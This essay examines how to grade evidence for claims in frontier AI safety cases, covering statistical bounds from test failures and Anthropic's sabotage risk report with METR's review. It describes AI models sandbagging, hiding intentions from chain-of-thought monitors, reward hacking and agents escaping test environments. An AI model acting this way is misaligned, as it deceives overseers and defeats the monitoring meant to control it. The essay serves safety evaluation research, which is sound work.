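# Grading the strength of evidence for claims in AI safety cases

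## What AI safety cases claim and why claims need grades

An AI safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an AI system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and offshore installations for decades. Since 2024, researchers and a few developers have been trying to write them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They worry about harms such as large cyberattacks, help with building weapons, and systems that humans can no longer control.

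The claims in a safety case vary widely in how well they are supported. A developer may have measured one, inferred another from that measurement, and assumed a third because nobody knows how to check it, yet all three usually look alike on the page. Grading a claim means marking next to it how strong its support is. Intelligence agencies, courts and safety engineers all use methods for doing this, and AI developers could borrow from any of them.

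### Claims, arguments and evidence

A developer writes a safety case to inform a decision about whether to take a large step, usually the release of a model. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and then a board or a regulator decides. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components: the objectives a system must meet to count as safe enough, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all of this holds, such as one form of public access with certain safeguards running. The system is presumed unsafe at the start. The conclusion must be about an outcome rather than a procedure, so a developer who shows that it ran the best available tests must also give a reason to think that the remaining risk is acceptable.

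Many authors lay out the reasoning in a safety case using a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. An argument is the rule that leads from evidence or smaller claims to the claim. Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts a reader can trust.

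A published template shows how the pieces fit. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, sketched how a developer might argue that a model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous. The top of their tree has three claims:

| Claim | What the template puts under it |
|---|---|
| C1.1: Deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk | C2.1 and C2.2, plus the assumption that conventional and novel attacks are the only kinds there are |
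| C2.1: The system gives no uplift to attackers who use conventional methods, in any realistic setting, even without safeguards | Attack scenarios, then stand-in tasks for each scenario, then test scores on those tasks |
| C2.2: The system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks | Monitoring after release, a plan for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the system offline |

"Uplift" means raising an attacker to the level of a more skilled one. To support C2.1, the developer first picks the easiest attack scenarios, reasoning that a system that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. The template's example is a technically minded non-expert who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Because nobody can run that experiment for real, the developer uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to find a string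 of characters hidden in a target system. The developer checks whether the model can bring the non-expert up to the score of a "cybersecurity apprentice", one tier higher. If it cannot, the developer infers that the model gives no dangerous help in this scenario, then repeats the argument for the other scenarios to conclude C2.1.

The template relies mainly on two kinds of step, decomposition and substitution. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, and it works only if the parts cover the whole claim. Substitution replaces a claim about real attacks with a claim about a test, and it works only if the test resembles the attacks. Goemans and colleagues write these conditions into the tree as side-claims, which is better than leaving them unstated. Some side-claims are supported by expert opinion or by trials with human players, but others are assumptions without evidence. The template gives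 three of these assumptions the same standing, although only one is harmless, because every attack is either conventional or novel by definition. The other two, which are not true by definition, are that the developer has thought of every relevant aspect of the stand-in tasks and that it has identified all the main ways in which testers can fail to bring out a model's abilities.

The branch for novel attacks is weaker. Monitoring and an emergency plan, if they work, show that a developer would notice and respond to a new kind of attack, but not that the system poses *no risk* of one. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, single out this node for a related fault: the template attaches evidence directly to the claim, with no argument connecting them. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm might arrive faster than monitoring can catch it (safety engineers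 call such a specific doubt a defeater), but they leave the answer to whoever writes a full case.

The template is an *inability* argument: the system cannot do the harmful thing, even with no safeguards around it. A *control* argument holds that the system cannot do the harmful thing given the safeguards in place. A *trustworthiness* argument holds that the system could do the harmful thing but won't, because it will consistently behave well. Inability is the simplest to test, and in 2024 Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers relied on it for most of their assurance, whether or not they spelled the argument out. But the argument no longer holds once a model can do the harmful thing. The developer then has to argue from safeguards or from the model's dispositions, where the gap between a test result and the claim it is meant to support tends to be larger.

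### System cards and risk reports

Developers already publish a good deal about their models, but mostly not as safety cases. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, behaviour and safeguards. It can contain all the evidence a safety case would need and still leave out the reasoning. According to Buhl and colleagues, a collection of decision-relevant information becomes a safety case only when someone explains why the information is enough. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), which assessed the leading companies, asked Anthropic to include in its cards the reasoning that ties each evaluation to a specific risk, along with its limitations. Without that reasoning, a reader who sees a model's score on a biology test has to guess what it implies about biological weapons.

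A risk report is a document in which a developer or evaluator argues how large a given risk from the developer's models is. Its conclusion may be that the risk is small, that it is moderate, or that nobody can tell, whereas a safety case is meant to establish that the system is safe enough. Ryan Greenblatt, writing on the blog of the research group Redwood Research in 2025, argued for roughly this reason that transparency efforts should concentrate on risk reports. He thought safety cases had bad "epistemic effects" and wanted developers to put their effort into gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case, when engineers do it properly, is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. Both kinds of document need grading, because an estimate of moderate risk can rest on guesswork as easily as a conclusion that the system is safe enough.

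Companies also publish safety frameworks, which are standing policies for how they will test their models and what they will do when a model crosses a capability threshold. Showing that a model falls below a threshold completes a safety case only if the developer can also justify the threshold.

### From nuclear plants to language models

The UK formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965. Elsewhere, assurance mostly meant following specific design rules, but accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s turned opinion against that approach. Critics held that the rules did not lead developers to examine the safety of the whole system. Energy, petrochemicals and transport moved towards safety cases, followed by defence, aerospace, software and autonomous vehicles. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in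 Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used diagram format.

Safety cases have spread, and practitioners mostly believe they are effective, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that they are. Critics have long complained of false assurance, because an adequate case is very hard to write and hard to review. Feakins and colleagues trace the term for this failure, "paper safety", to Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan. The term describes a safety case that people produce to confirm a decision they have already made.

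The idea of safety cases reached frontier AI in 2024, when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) began a research programme to sketch what such cases might contain. By then, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both written something like a safety case into their plans for more capable models. AISI said that nobody could yet write a full safety case for systems much more advanced than those of the day, because every method for making such systems safe depended on unanswered scientific questions.

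Lee and colleagues explain why the older practice fits AI badly. Engineers can check an aircraft control system against its specification, but the makers of a language model train it on a vast body of text and find out afterwards what it can do. Often there is no agreed right answer to test against, so evaluators compare the model with the people or software that did the job before, which may never have been certified either. A business that builds on another company's model may also find that the supplier has changed it since the last assessment.

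Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, accept that the technology is new but think AI researchers have adopted the name of the safety case without much of the method. They point out that the argument for AI safety cases relies on the record of safety cases in other industries, which lends no support if AI safety cases don't use the techniques behind it. In their view, the largest omission is evidence from the whole life of a system. An aero engine is fit to fly because of decisions its makers took and documented throughout development, and test flights without a crash are only one part of that evidence. AI safety cases, by contrast, mostly argue at the point of release that the developer looked for dangerous behaviour and did not find it. Feakins and colleagues would want to see, for example, what the developer did to keep weapons-related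 material out of the training data, and whether managers weighed the risks of a new model design before building it.

The criticism is fairer about development than about what follows release, since the cyber template does call for monitoring and a way to withdraw the model. The template was also presented as a proof of concept. The omission still matters for grading, because a test that finds no problem is weaker evidence on its own than when combined with a documented reason, from training, to expect that result. A reader who sees only the conclusion cannot tell whether the developer has such a reason.

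### Yes-or-no claims on partial evidence

The top claim in a safety case is normally a yes-or-no statement that the system does not pose unacceptable risk. Goemans and colleagues concede that their upper claims tend to be vague and "not directly provable", and that their template treats any substantiated claim as 100% true, while a real developer would believe different claims to different degrees. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examine the same template in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They argue that in most practical safety cases nobody can make the top claim unequivocally, so the reader has to ask how confident to be in it, which the tree of claims alone does not show.

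Writing the claim as a number does not remove the problem. Buhl and colleagues, in an illustrative sketch, defined unacceptable risk as at least one chance in ten million per year of causing an event with a thousand or more deaths. Goemans and colleagues deliberately used words instead, because no one could yet reliably convert a score on a hacking exercise into such a probability, and a figure would suggest rigour that did not exist. That seems right for 2024, and there is little reason to think the conversion has since become easy. But without a figure, a developer can adjust the meaning of "unacceptable" to fit the test results. Barrett and colleagues describe a trade-off that applies with or without numbers, and a reader needs to know which option the developer chose. A developer can make a sweeping claim with low confidence, such as no cyber risk at all, or a narrower claim with more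 confidence, such as a stated ceiling on the chance of losses above a stated sum.

By late 2026 the complaint had spread well beyond specialists in assurance. Ajeya Cotra, who investigates AI companies with the evaluation group METR but was giving her personal views, wrote in September that the companies' claims about loss-of-control risk and how they manage it were "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. Her example in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) was alignment benchmarks, which are meant to show whether a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Companies publish the scores, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model better behaved or only taught it to do well on the benchmark. A sentence in a company document can easily fail to distinguish the measured score from the good behaviour inferred from it. Cotra wants more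 evidence published first, with verification of claims to come later.

In November 2026, the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten critical gaps in the country's AI safety arrangements in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The third was a lack of independent verification of safety claims. AISI is not a regulator and tests models by voluntary agreement with their developers. The committee warned that such cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, or action when the government and the company disagree about its safety. The committee had in mind recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems. Those incidents also make the general argument that models are unable to cause harm more difficult to sustain than it was when Goemans and colleagues wrote.

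The committee and Cotra describe different obstacles, and a verifier with legal powers would still face the one Cotra describes. Given access to the model, the verifier could rerun the capture-the-flag exercises and confirm or correct the score. But the verifier would have nothing to rerun for the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, unless the developer had first written down what it observed, what it assumed, and what finding would count against the claim.

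## Directly evidenced, inferred and unknown claims

Developers need labels that two people would apply in the same way to separate what was observed from what was assumed. A claim is *directly evidenced` if it goes no further than what someone observed, under the conditions in which they observed it. It is *inferred* if it goes further and depends on an assumption linking it to the observations. It is *unknown* if the argument depends on whether it is true, but the available evidence favours neither answer or nobody has looked.

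One way to tell direct evidence from inference is to ask whether the claim could be false even if the test records were completely accurate. "The model solved 36 of these 300 tasks" is directly evidenced, because accurate records would guarantee that it is true. "The model's success rate is 12%" is inferred, because another 300 attempts might give 9%. The linking assumption is whatever rules out the cases in which the records are right and the claim is wrong.

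Under this test, if a model breaks into a practice server once, the developer has direct evidence that it can break into that server with the tools it used, but no number of failures gives direct evidence that it can't. Statements that are true by definition, such as the cyber template's split of attacks into conventional and novel, need no label.

The boundary between inferred and unknown is harder to draw. I would call a conclusion unknown if the developer has no reason to believe the assumption linking it to the data, however much data there is. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) applies much the same rule to AI evaluations. It argues that when developers can't justify the assumptions behind a test, nobody should draw conclusions about the model beyond that test, though the test may still be worth running.

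The three labels describe the evidence for a claim, not the probability that it is true. For example, the claim that the sun will rise tomorrow is inferred, but it is almost certain. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) make the same point about their own scale in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They reviewed 19 studies of dangerous traits in AI models and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the supporting evidence has serious flaws, not that the risk is small.

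### From 300 failures to a safe deployment

Suppose a model fails all 300 of its attempts at hacking exercises in testing. The developer wants to conclude that the model is safe to release, and reaches that conclusion in three steps.

| Claim | What the developer must assume to reach it |
|---|---|
| The model failed all 300 attempts in this test | Nothing beyond accurate records and an agreed meaning of "failed" |
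| Its failure would be as consistent on similar tasks | The attempts were independent and fairly represent those tasks |
| It cannot do this, meaning real attacks of this type | An attacker needs the skills that the exercises test, and the testers drew out everything the model can do |
| Deployment is safe | The developer has thought of every serious route to harm, and conditions after release match those it planned for |

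Even claims in the top row need careful checking. A script that searches the model's output for a hidden string can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. Medical reviewers face the same problem when a trial reports no side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

Concluding that a model cannot do a task because it failed test exercises requires two assumptions, which people often conflate. The first is that the exercises are a good proxy for the real task. Barnett and Thiergart point out that success at the exercise must be *necessary* for success at the attack, since otherwise the model might fail the exercise and still reach the target another way. The second is that the testers elicited the model's best performance. Both assumptions are easier to defend when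 the concern is human misuse. Evaluators can fine-tune the model or test a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access, so evaluators are better placed to draw out its abilities. When a model acts on its own, there are no human users to compare evaluators with, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to show that testers have reached the limit of its abilities.

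The last step moves from claims about the model to claims about the world. According to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), safety depends on outcomes, not just on a model's outputs. A developer could know everything about the model's hacking skills and still be wrong about safety if the harm came from persuasion or a faulty billing system.

### What zero successes can establish

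The step from the test to similar tasks is the only one with a standard calculation behind it. Let *p* be the model's true chance of success on each attempt, and suppose the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest success rate still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

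The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation is good once *n* is above 30, and for 300 attempts it gives 1%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to use the rule when reporting a series of operations with no deaths, and reminded them that a complication absent from a series can still happen.

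The bound means that if the true rate were 1% or higher, a clean run of 300 would occur at most one time in twenty. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, which would require a view, held before the test, about what the rate was likely to be. The 1% figure is also not the best estimate of the rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that analysts who use the upper bound in later calculations to be cautious can end up making worse decisions.

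A rate under 1% may also be less comforting than it sounds. If the true success rate were 0.5%, the model would still fail all 300 attempts about 22% of the time, and an attacker who made 1,000 attempts could expect five successes.

The bound is an inferred claim, even though it comes from arithmetic, because it assumes the attempts are independent. If the 300 attempts were 30 exercises with ten tries each, the later tries at each exercise would add less information, because a model that fails an exercise once will probably fail it again. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction, dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of tries per exercise and ρ is the correlation between them. A mild correlation of 0.1 cuts 300 attempts to an effective 158, which would roughly double the bound. If all the tries at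 an exercise always had the same result, the developer would have 30 independent results and a bound of about 10%. The correction is only approximate, so Kaur recommends a statistical model of the clustering for the final figure.

Kaur's example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 shows how much the unit of measurement matters. The card reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card did not give the number of harmful responses. It therefore supports a claim about prompts, but users receive responses and would want to know the rate per response.

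The bound does not cover changes to anything the testers held fixed, such as a different task, a better prompt, extra tools or a more skilled user. Kaur argues that a harm rate is a property of the whole test setup, not just of the model. The setup includes how testers probed the model, the scoring rule, the threat they had in mind and how they chose the prompts. The rate can change when any of these changes, even if the model stays the same. Without an assumption connecting test inputs to real ones, a test that finds no harm puts no limit on harm after release, because dangerous inputs might be rare in the test and common among users.

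That assumption can easily be wrong. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, though, so the test prompts may be much closer to what real attackers type.

Some papers already state results of this sort well. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports a system that turned written descriptions into valid engineering models in all 604 test cases. The paper gives a 95% bound of about 0.5% on the failure rate and applies it only to cases drawn from the tested mixture, not to arbitrary inputs. A verdict reported without its numbers is less helpful. The protocol in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) returned "safety confirmed" after finding no false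 positives in 20 components, with an upper limit of 14% on the false-positive rate and a tolerance, fixed in advance, of 20%. The paper reports both figures, but a reader who saw only the verdict would probably assume a much stronger result.

### Kinds of inference

The assumptions in the chain of inference fail for different reasons, so a developer who marks a claim "inferred" should also state the kind of inference.

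A developer who generalises from a test sample to real use assumes that the cases it tested represent the cases it cares about. More testing helps, but a widely used model may answer billions of queries a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows that a test can miss failures simply because it is too small, even when its queries come from the same source as the real ones. Its method estimates the probability that each query produces the bad behaviour, rather than recording a pass or fail, then takes the ten highest probabilities in the test set and extends their trend to a larger number of queries. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is accurate enough to be useful for planning, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety claim.

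More testing does not help if the test measures the wrong thing. A 2016 study found that software could detect a diabetic eye disease in photographs about as well as specialists did. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) accepts this as support for that specific task, but asks for further evidence that the software works in the clinic where doctors intend to use it. In AI development, the gap between what is tested and what is claimed is often wider. A tester may give a language model a questionnaire about how it would behave and treat the answers as evidence about an agent, which is the same model with tools and the ability to act. *Questionnaire Responses* calls the assumption that the answers carry over to the agent "scaffold-generalization", where the scaffold is the software around the model.

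Developers seldom repeat every test for each release, so they rely on results for the previous model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked how well this works at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. After release, they repeated the count on real traffic. For GPT-5.4, they compared this method with assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one.

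The simulation was more accurate than the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories of misbehaviour, and no better on average. But real rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation was more accurate in eight of them. Old results are a good guide to a new model until something changes, which is when a safety case most needs a reliable forecast. The simulation greatly underestimated calculator hacking, a way of gaming the training reward that appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of the error to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. If OpenAI had published only the forecast, readers could not have known that it depended on the simulated tools.

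A safety case also has to stay valid over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was changing the models' standing instructions at the same time. Claims about models that don't exist yet are weaker still. Safety plans often assume that a milder ability will appear as a warning before a dangerous one, with enough time between them to stop. Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody can predict how long that gap will be, or whether there will be one. By the rule above, a claim that depends on the gap is unknown.

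### Kinds of unknown

"Unknown" covers at least five situations, and each calls for a different response.

Often nobody has tested a claim, and it should then be marked unknown. This is harder than it sounds because a related result is always available to fill the gap. *PresenceBench* (2026), an evaluation of how language models adapt to a user's state, correctly assigns no safety status to the cases that nobody rated. Its human raters found 13 failures in the 360 safety cases they examined.

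The test may instead have given no clear answer. In the same evaluation, one way of steering the model produced 6 failures in 72 cases, against 1 in 72 for the plain model. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points. Reporting only "no significant difference" could mislead readers into thinking there was no difference, when the data are also compatible with a serious harm. *PresenceBench* treats the imbalance as a hypothesis for later work.

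*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) offers a rule for such cases, designed for promises that software will keep its error rate within a limit. A promise counts as kept if the whole confidence interval lies within the limit, as broken if the whole interval lies above it, and as undetermined otherwise. The same rule works for the hacking test. Provided the sampling assumptions hold, 300 failures are enough for a safety case that needs a success rate below 2%, but they leave the claim unknown if the case needs a rate below 0.1%. A developer therefore has to state the limit before anyone can label the result, and preferably before running the test.

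Studies can also contradict each other. Uuk and colleagues found two studies of autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. One gave weak evidence for this ability and the other weak evidence against it, so they rated the matter "speculative". They give the same rating to any single study with a disqualifying flaw. I think that is a mistake, because a reader should know whether the studies conflict and someone needs to find out why, or whether a study is flawed and needs replacing.

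Sometimes the developer knows the answer to a question but won't publish it, perhaps because the details would help an attacker. The safety case should record the answer as withheld, since only the reader doesn't know it. More testing is unnecessary because the developer already has the answer, and an outside reviewer with access could settle the question.

Unknown claims are those that nobody can settle with present methods. Uuk and colleagues note that realistic tests of the most dangerous traits may be impossible to run responsibly, which limits the strength of the evidence but doesn't show that the trait is absent. For very rare harms, the limit is the number of tests. Kaur assumes that a developer could afford at most 100,000 independent prompts. If the feared rate of harm is below about 14 in a million, even a test with no harmful responses can't double the odds that the model's true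 rate is half the feared rate rather than the full rate. For such harms, Kaur advises no longer asking for larger benchmarks and instead stating which other evidence supports the argument.

Even this label needs a method next to it. Kaur's limit applies to a fixed list of prompts. A skilled team that nearly always breaks a dangerous model, and rarely breaks an acceptable one, learns far more from each failed campaign. (If the model can tell that it is under test, any of these results is worth less.)

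### The objection that no observation is direct

Philosophers of science have long argued that observation depends on theory. Similarly, even directly evidenced claims in a safety case involve judgment. To report that "the model failed 300 times", someone had to choose the exercises, set a time limit and decide what would count as success. If partial progress counted, the same 300 transcripts might contain 40 successes. The claim that "the model gave no harmful answers" involves even more judgment, because a person or another model had to decide which answers were harmful.

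*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) uses a framework from political science to show where theoretical assumptions enter a measurement. Researchers start with a loose background concept, such as stereotyping, and define it precisely. They then turn the definition into a procedure, such as instructions for people who label the outputs, and use it to produce scores. Errors can enter at each stage. On this view, a claim is more direct when less interpretation went into the scores.

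I think the objection is right about observation but only slightly weakens the label, which just has to mark where the two sides stop agreeing on how to check a claim. Suppose the developer and the reviewer agree to run the 300 attempts with these tools and to count a success when the hidden string appears in the output. Relative to that method, "the model failed all 300 attempts" is directly evidenced. Either side can rerun the test or read the logs without a theory of hacking. Williams and colleagues similarly describe their misbehaviour rates as outputs of fixed measurement procedures that they have validated but that may be imperfect.

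If a reviewer rejects the scoring rule, the claim is no longer directly evidenced for that reviewer, and the developer has to defend the rule as an assumption. Agreement on a method also doesn't make it good. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency* points out that several indicators may agree only because they share a bias. For example, two companies could use the same lenient grader and accept each other's results. A directly evidenced claim should therefore state its method, as in "no harmful answers according to this grader, using these instructions", and a claim about harm itself should remain classified as inferred.

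### Claim, evidence or step

So far the labels have applied to claims. They could also apply to the evidence or to the inference from evidence to claim, and the choice matters when something goes wrong. For example, six months after release, outside researchers might give the model better tools and find that it solves several of the exercises it used to fail.

In the safety case, a grade on the evidence might be "strong: 300 attempts, complete logs". That grade would still be correct after the discovery, because the model did fail those attempts with the old tools, so the case would look unaffected. A grade on the claim would be "the model cannot do this: inferred", which would not change either, since the claim is still inferred. But if the step from evidence to claim were marked "assumes that the testers drew out the model's full ability", a reader could see at once that this assumption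 had failed. The reader could also look for the same assumption elsewhere, such as under the claims about biological weapons, where nobody has yet tried the new tools.

The best place for the label is therefore the step from exercises to hacking ability. Educational testing reached a similar position decades ago. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) follows the psychologist Samuel Messick, who held that researchers validate the inferences they draw from a test score, not the test itself. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) instead prefers an older account, in which a test measures an ability if its scores relate to measures of other abilities as a theory predicts. Using that account would affect what counts as support for the step, but the developer would still have to label it.

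A board member will read the claims but not the steps, so the claims need labels too. The author can derive each claim's label from the steps beneath it. A claim is unknown if it depends on a step that has no support. If every step has some support, the claim is inferred, and its assumptions should appear beside it. A claim is directly evidenced only if it follows from the record without any assumption that the two sides dispute.

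Design targets, verified values, assumptions and placeholders are also hard to tell apart in engineering models, which show them all in the same way. *Models as Governed Interfaces for AI-Native MBSE* (Gower, Henshaw and Ji, 2026) examines a public model of the Apollo 11 mission, a structured digital description of the rocket and its requirements. In this model, the first stage must produce at least 34.5 meganewtons of thrust at liftoff, but its five engines produce 6.77 meganewtons each, for a total of only 33.85. Nothing in the model flags the conflict or shows where the required thrust or the engine thrust came from.

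Gower and colleagues want to require a status from a fixed list for every important value, with a marker for values whose basis is still unresolved. Anyone who lowers a status, such as from verified to assumed, would have to record a reason. They tested part of this on three commercial language models, asking fifteen questions about the reasons for the design. Under deadline pressure, nine of fifteen answers contained material with no basis in the engineering model. Adding notes on status and source roughly halved such failures. This was a small trial on language models, so it shows little about how human reviewers would respond. Gower and colleagues also foresee that the scheme could decay if engineers mark everything "unresolved" because that is the easiest way to pass the check.

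*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) is about giving an official status to unsettled claims, which are claims that can't be decided by looking at the object or by mechanically applying an agreed rule. The worry is that people will later take "accepted" to mean "true". Brandes lists ten questions that a record of the decision should answer. Answering two of them would improve almost any safety case: what does the status *not* establish, and what must stay true for it to hold? For the claim "the model cannot do this", the answers might be that the status does not cover fine-tuned versions, and that it lapses when someone publishes better tools.

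A form with these questions guarantees very little. Brandes found that an earlier version of the format accepted a record with the claim, rule and limits all empty. Stricter automatic checks can catch blank fields but not false entries. To check whether the 300 attempts took place as described, a reviewer needs evidence from outside the record, such as logs held by someone the developer does not control.

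## How developers and outside reviewers grade claims today

In October 2025, Anthropic published a risk report on its model Claude Opus 4 and graded its reasons for thinking the model posed little risk. The evaluation group METR reviewed the report and graded it on a different scale. Both have since done the same for more capable models, so there is a short record of how such grades work in practice.

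### Strong, moderate and weak

Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) defines sabotage risk as the risk that a model, acting on its own and against its developer's wishes, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was "very low, but not completely negligible" for Opus 4, based on three key claims. The first is that Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. The second is that it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when prompted to. The third is that it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same across interactions.

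Each of the three claims is that the model lacks something, so a model could make them look true by deceiving its testers. Anthropic addresses this possibility for each claim. For example, it argues that Opus 4 is unlikely to be faking its unreliability, because the company tried hard to train it to be reliable, and it would be hard for a model to keep underperforming through that training.

Anthropic then lists "mitigating factors", facts that make harm less likely, for each of nine pathways from sabotage to catastrophe, and labels each factor strong, moderate or weak. A summary table has one column for the model's lack of any inclination to follow each pathway and another for monitoring and related safeguards. Of the 18 labels in these two columns, four are strong, eleven are moderate and three are weak.

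Each label shows how much a factor adds to Anthropic's assurance about one pathway, so the same fact can have different labels for different pathways. The model's apparent lack of dangerous goals is a strong factor for three pathways and a moderate one for the other six. Some pathways require a model to misbehave repeatedly, which is unlikely without a stable goal, while others require only a few acts, which a model with no lasting goal might still commit in a very unusual situation. A single grade for the whole report would have hidden this difference.

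A "weak" label can have different causes, though. For the pathway in which a model quietly underperforms at safety research, Anthropic rates monitoring as weak because the behaviour might leave nothing for monitors to read. It also rates a test for this behaviour as weak because it doubts that its testers got the model to show everything it could do. A developer would fix the first problem with a different safeguard and the second with a better test.

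Anthropic gives no rule for combining the labels. The pathway in which a model leaks company information has one moderate factor, one weak one, and none stronger. Anthropic says it is least able to rule out this pathway, which it also considers the furthest from direct catastrophic harm. Its low estimate of the total risk therefore depends partly on how bad each outcome would be, which the labels don't measure.

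The report gives no numerical estimate of the risk either. Anthropic says it does not understand the pathways well enough for its staff to agree on a precise probability. Without a number, "very low" has no definition. METR's reviewers, who agreed with Anthropic, called the risk "low" in their summary and "very low" later in the same document.

### How METR scores a report

In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers scored each major claim on three dimensions:

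| Dimension | What the reviewers ask |
|---|---|
| Adequacy of information | Does the developer explain the evidence clearly, or would a little more information clear up an ambiguity? |
| Analytical rigor | Does the reasoning support the claim, and does the developer judge the strength of its own evidence correctly? |
| Agreement | Does the evidence, from this report or from anywhere else, strongly support the claim? |

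The reviewers also graded each of their objections by severity. A *minor* issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A *significant* issue adds meaningful uncertainty about a claim, but they don't think it affects the key conclusion. A *critical* issue probably affects the key conclusion.

METR raised a minor objection about adequacy of information to Anthropic's argument about training for reliability, because the company had not described the training. If the training used mostly short tasks, a model could still pretend to be bad at long ones, which are the tasks that matter for sabotage.

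METR scored 16 claims. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two, which concerned hiding reasoning and dangerous goals. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some issues in the final list were new, so the difference between the two counts is not the number of issues Anthropic resolved.

Two of the three remaining significant issues were about what a model might do without writing it down. Many of Anthropic's tests rely on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. METR thought Opus 4 might have learned to keep quiet about bad intentions, or to recognise a test, without any written reasoning. The third was that Anthropic had labelled each pathway by how complex the required actions would be, but had not explained how it judged complexity. For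 at least two pathways, that complexity depends heavily on Anthropic's own precautions.

METR's method rates agreement and rigor separately, which is its most useful feature. A reviewer may believe a claim and still think that the developer has argued for it badly, and a single score could not show both opinions. The severity scale is less satisfactory, because METR measures every issue against the same final conclusion. A report could contain a dozen significant issues and no critical ones, and METR has no rule for how many is too many. Flaws also rate as less severe when a model is weak. If Opus 4 could not carry out complex sabotage anyway, the conclusion would hold despite serious flaws in the rest of the argument, but the same flaws could be critical in a report on a stronger model.

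### Marking the evidence that matters most

Anthropic gave three kinds of support for its claim that Opus 4 is unreliable: formal evaluations, informal testing, and the model's similarity to its predecessors. METR objected that readers could not tell which mattered most. It made a similar complaint about the claim on hiding reasoning, although Anthropic had said there that its targeted tests mattered less than its other evidence. METR wanted Anthropic to mark the critical evidence, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it had come out differently or turned out to be wrong.

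METR called this a minor issue, which seems too lenient, because Anthropic had to correct one of its own facts during the review. It had first told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to keep the intentions but leave them out of its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. If Anthropic had marked which claims depended on this fact, readers could have checked whether it had revised all of them.

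Marks of this kind would also help readers see which evidence they can ignore. Anthropic cited users' ability to trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules as a sign that the model's abilities were limited. METR replied that this is barely any evidence about how well the model handles complex tasks. The conclusion would be the same without the rule-breaking evidence, but that is not stated in the report.

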